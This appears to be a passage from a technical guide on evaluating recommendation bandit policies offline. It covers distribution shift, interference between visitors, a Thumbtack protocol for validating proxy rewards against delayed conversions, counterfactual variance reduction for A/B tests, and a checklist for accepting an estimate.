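**Changes over time.** Yahoo!'s test used the same ten days for both groups, so it didn't show how well November's log would predict December's clicks. At Netflix, a new television home screen made a different artwork format the main one. The combined model's largest offline gain, 5.7%, was on this format, while it had made almost no difference on the old main format. Its live gain was 0.233% during the launch, compared with 0.127% in the earlier test. When an analyst knows that such a change is coming, it helps to estimate the gain for each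 format separately and weight the gains by the expected new mix of formats.

**Effects between visitors.** Suppose an advertiser pays for 1,000 clicks a day, and in a day's test on 1% of visitors, a new policy gets the advert 100 clicks. If the policy served all visitors, the budget would run out after about a tenth of them. Neither the random log nor a small live test would reveal this.

Two algorithms tested on the same visitor can also affect each other. Zhang and colleagues found that their second method, which computed both rankings, was misleading when one algorithm was much better at using a visitor's recent activity. The better algorithm gained an unfair advantage from activity the other had generated.

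### When the real reward takes weeks

Many sites care about an outcome that takes weeks to arrive, such as a purchase. They often train a bandit on a quicker *proxy reward*, such as a click on the same day. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack published a protocol for this situation in August 2026. Their log came from push notifications with about five message variants, and the outcome that mattered was a conversion within 30 days. The protocol has five steps:

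1. **Check that the proxy points the right way.** Calculate the average proxy reward and the average final outcome for each action. Actions that do better on one should tend to do better on the other.
2. **Check that personalisation is worth having.** Compare the contextual policy with the best single action and with a bandit that ignores context, as well as with random choice.
3. **Check that an algorithm can learn from the proxy quickly enough.** Replay the log and see how fast performance improves.
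4. **Calculate the intervals correctly.** Use a doubly robust estimate and the percentiles of bootstrap results. The average of many bootstrap results hardly varies, so an interval around that average can look precise when the estimate isn't.
5. **Plan for the delay.** Add up the wait for the first rewards, the time to enrol enough users, and the time the final outcome takes. More traffic shortens only the second of these.

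#### Where a single score went wrong

At Thumbtack, the first step revealed a serious problem with the same-day reward. Users with a higher reward were more likely to convert later, but the messages with the highest rewards had some of the lowest conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. An accurate offline estimate of the same-day reward would therefore have favoured the wrong messages. Five messages are too few to establish the correlation firmly, but its sign reversed when the researchers counted rewards over a longer period.

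A simulation with a known answer reproduced the problem. The proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with the final outcome across individual users, but it ranked the actions in exactly the reverse order. The policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than random choice.

The second step prevents us from mistaking a gain over random choice for a benefit of personalisation. In simulations with five actions and no benefit from personalisation, a contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned to avoid the worse actions. A policy that ignored context could have done the same.

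For the third step, the researchers created two proxies that favoured the same actions, but one was available at every event and the other at only 10% of events. After training on the whole log, both produced equally good policies, so an ordinary offline score showed a tie. In a replay, the algorithm with the more frequent proxy was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

The fourth step matters most when the estimate depends on a reward model. On about 10,000 events from a fashion shop, the direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which missed the policy's true click rate of 0.420%. The intervals from importance weighting contained the true rate but were about twenty times as wide.

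#### Why the order of the curves is more reliable than their height

Lee and colleagues ignore the height of the replay curves because replay keeps so few events. They also ran each replay along a single path through the log, which makes the intervals too narrow. Their log came from the random half of an experiment, where conditions may have differed from those under the live contextual policy.

Problems that shift both curves equally don't change their order, but noise can still reverse it. In the Thumbtack data, the more frequent reward was ahead, but the intervals overlapped, so the researchers treat even the order as a reason to run a live test, not as proof.

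Lee and colleagues later deployed the proxy the protocol had chosen, while keeping 10% of the traffic random. The new random data again suggested that a one-day reward would promote messages that did poorly over 25 days. The overall business result showed no gain. They attributed this to the messages being too similar for most users, since the policy beat random choice by 43% in the one segment where the messages clearly differed. That finding was exploratory, and they didn't assign the old and new rewards at random, which would settle the matter.

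### Making the live test small

A live test can use some of the same statistics as an offline comparison. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when both policies would show a visitor the same article, the visitor's click adds noise to the comparison but no information. Suppose a share f of visitors gets the new policy π′ and the rest get π. Each reward then has the weight

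(π′(a | x) − π(a | x)) / (f π′(a | x) + (1 − f) π(a | x)),

and the average of weight × reward over all visitors is an unbiased estimate of V(π′) − V(π). The weight is zero wherever the policies agree.

In the earlier example, two policies agree for 90% of visitors and have overall click rates of 4.0% and 4.2%. An ordinary live test with equal groups needs about 310,000 visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using these weights reduces that to about 39,000, but the site has to record what both policies would have done at every visit.

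If the two policies never make the same choice, the method gives no advantage over an ordinary test. Sakhi and colleagues also show that the advantage disappears when a reward depends on a long series of choices, because even similar policies rarely make the same choices throughout. Jeunen adds that splitting traffic equally between the two policies doesn't always give the most precise estimate.

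### A checklist for accepting an estimate

An estimate should pass the first five steps before anybody uses it to make a decision.

1. **Check the log.** It should pass the tests of propensities, weights and missing rewards described earlier. If it doesn't, no estimate from it is safe to use.
2. **Check the overlap and the effective sample size, using recorded propensities.** Fitted ones can make the worst cases look the safest. When Li replaced the true propensities with a single constant, the group of simulated cases with the highest apparent effective sample size also had the largest IPS error.
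3. **Check the reward.** Use only events old enough for their rewards to have arrived. If the reward is a proxy, compare its ranking of the actions with that of the final outcome, and stop if they clearly disagree.
4. **Compare the new policy with the current one on the same log.** Choose both policies without looking at that log's rewards, and calculate an interval for the difference. If even its upper end is too small to be worth having, drop the new policy. If the interval is too wide to decide, collect more data or go to a live test.
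5. **Repeat the comparison for separate weeks and types of visitor.** If visitors come back often, repeat it by the number of times they have seen the article. A gain that comes from one unusual week may not last.
6. **Compare offline and live results for policies that have already run.** Suppose the current policy scores 4.4% offline and 4.0% live, a ratio of 1.1. A new policy that scores 4.84% offline should then get about 4.4% live. But if ratios at this site differ by up to 10% between policies, the live rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 4.9%, so the apparent gain may not exist.
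7. **Decide whether to test live.** Accept the offline estimate if the gain is well above both its statistical error and the differences found in step 6, and the site can easily reverse the change. Otherwise, run a small live test. A test is also necessary if the new policy repeats articles much more often than the log does, or if visitors compete for something limited.
8. **Plan the live test before starting it.** Set its size and the result that would justify a launch. Run it for whole weeks and wait for late rewards. If it succeeds, increase the policy's share of traffic in stages, keeping some visitors on the old policy, and check whether the gain changes.
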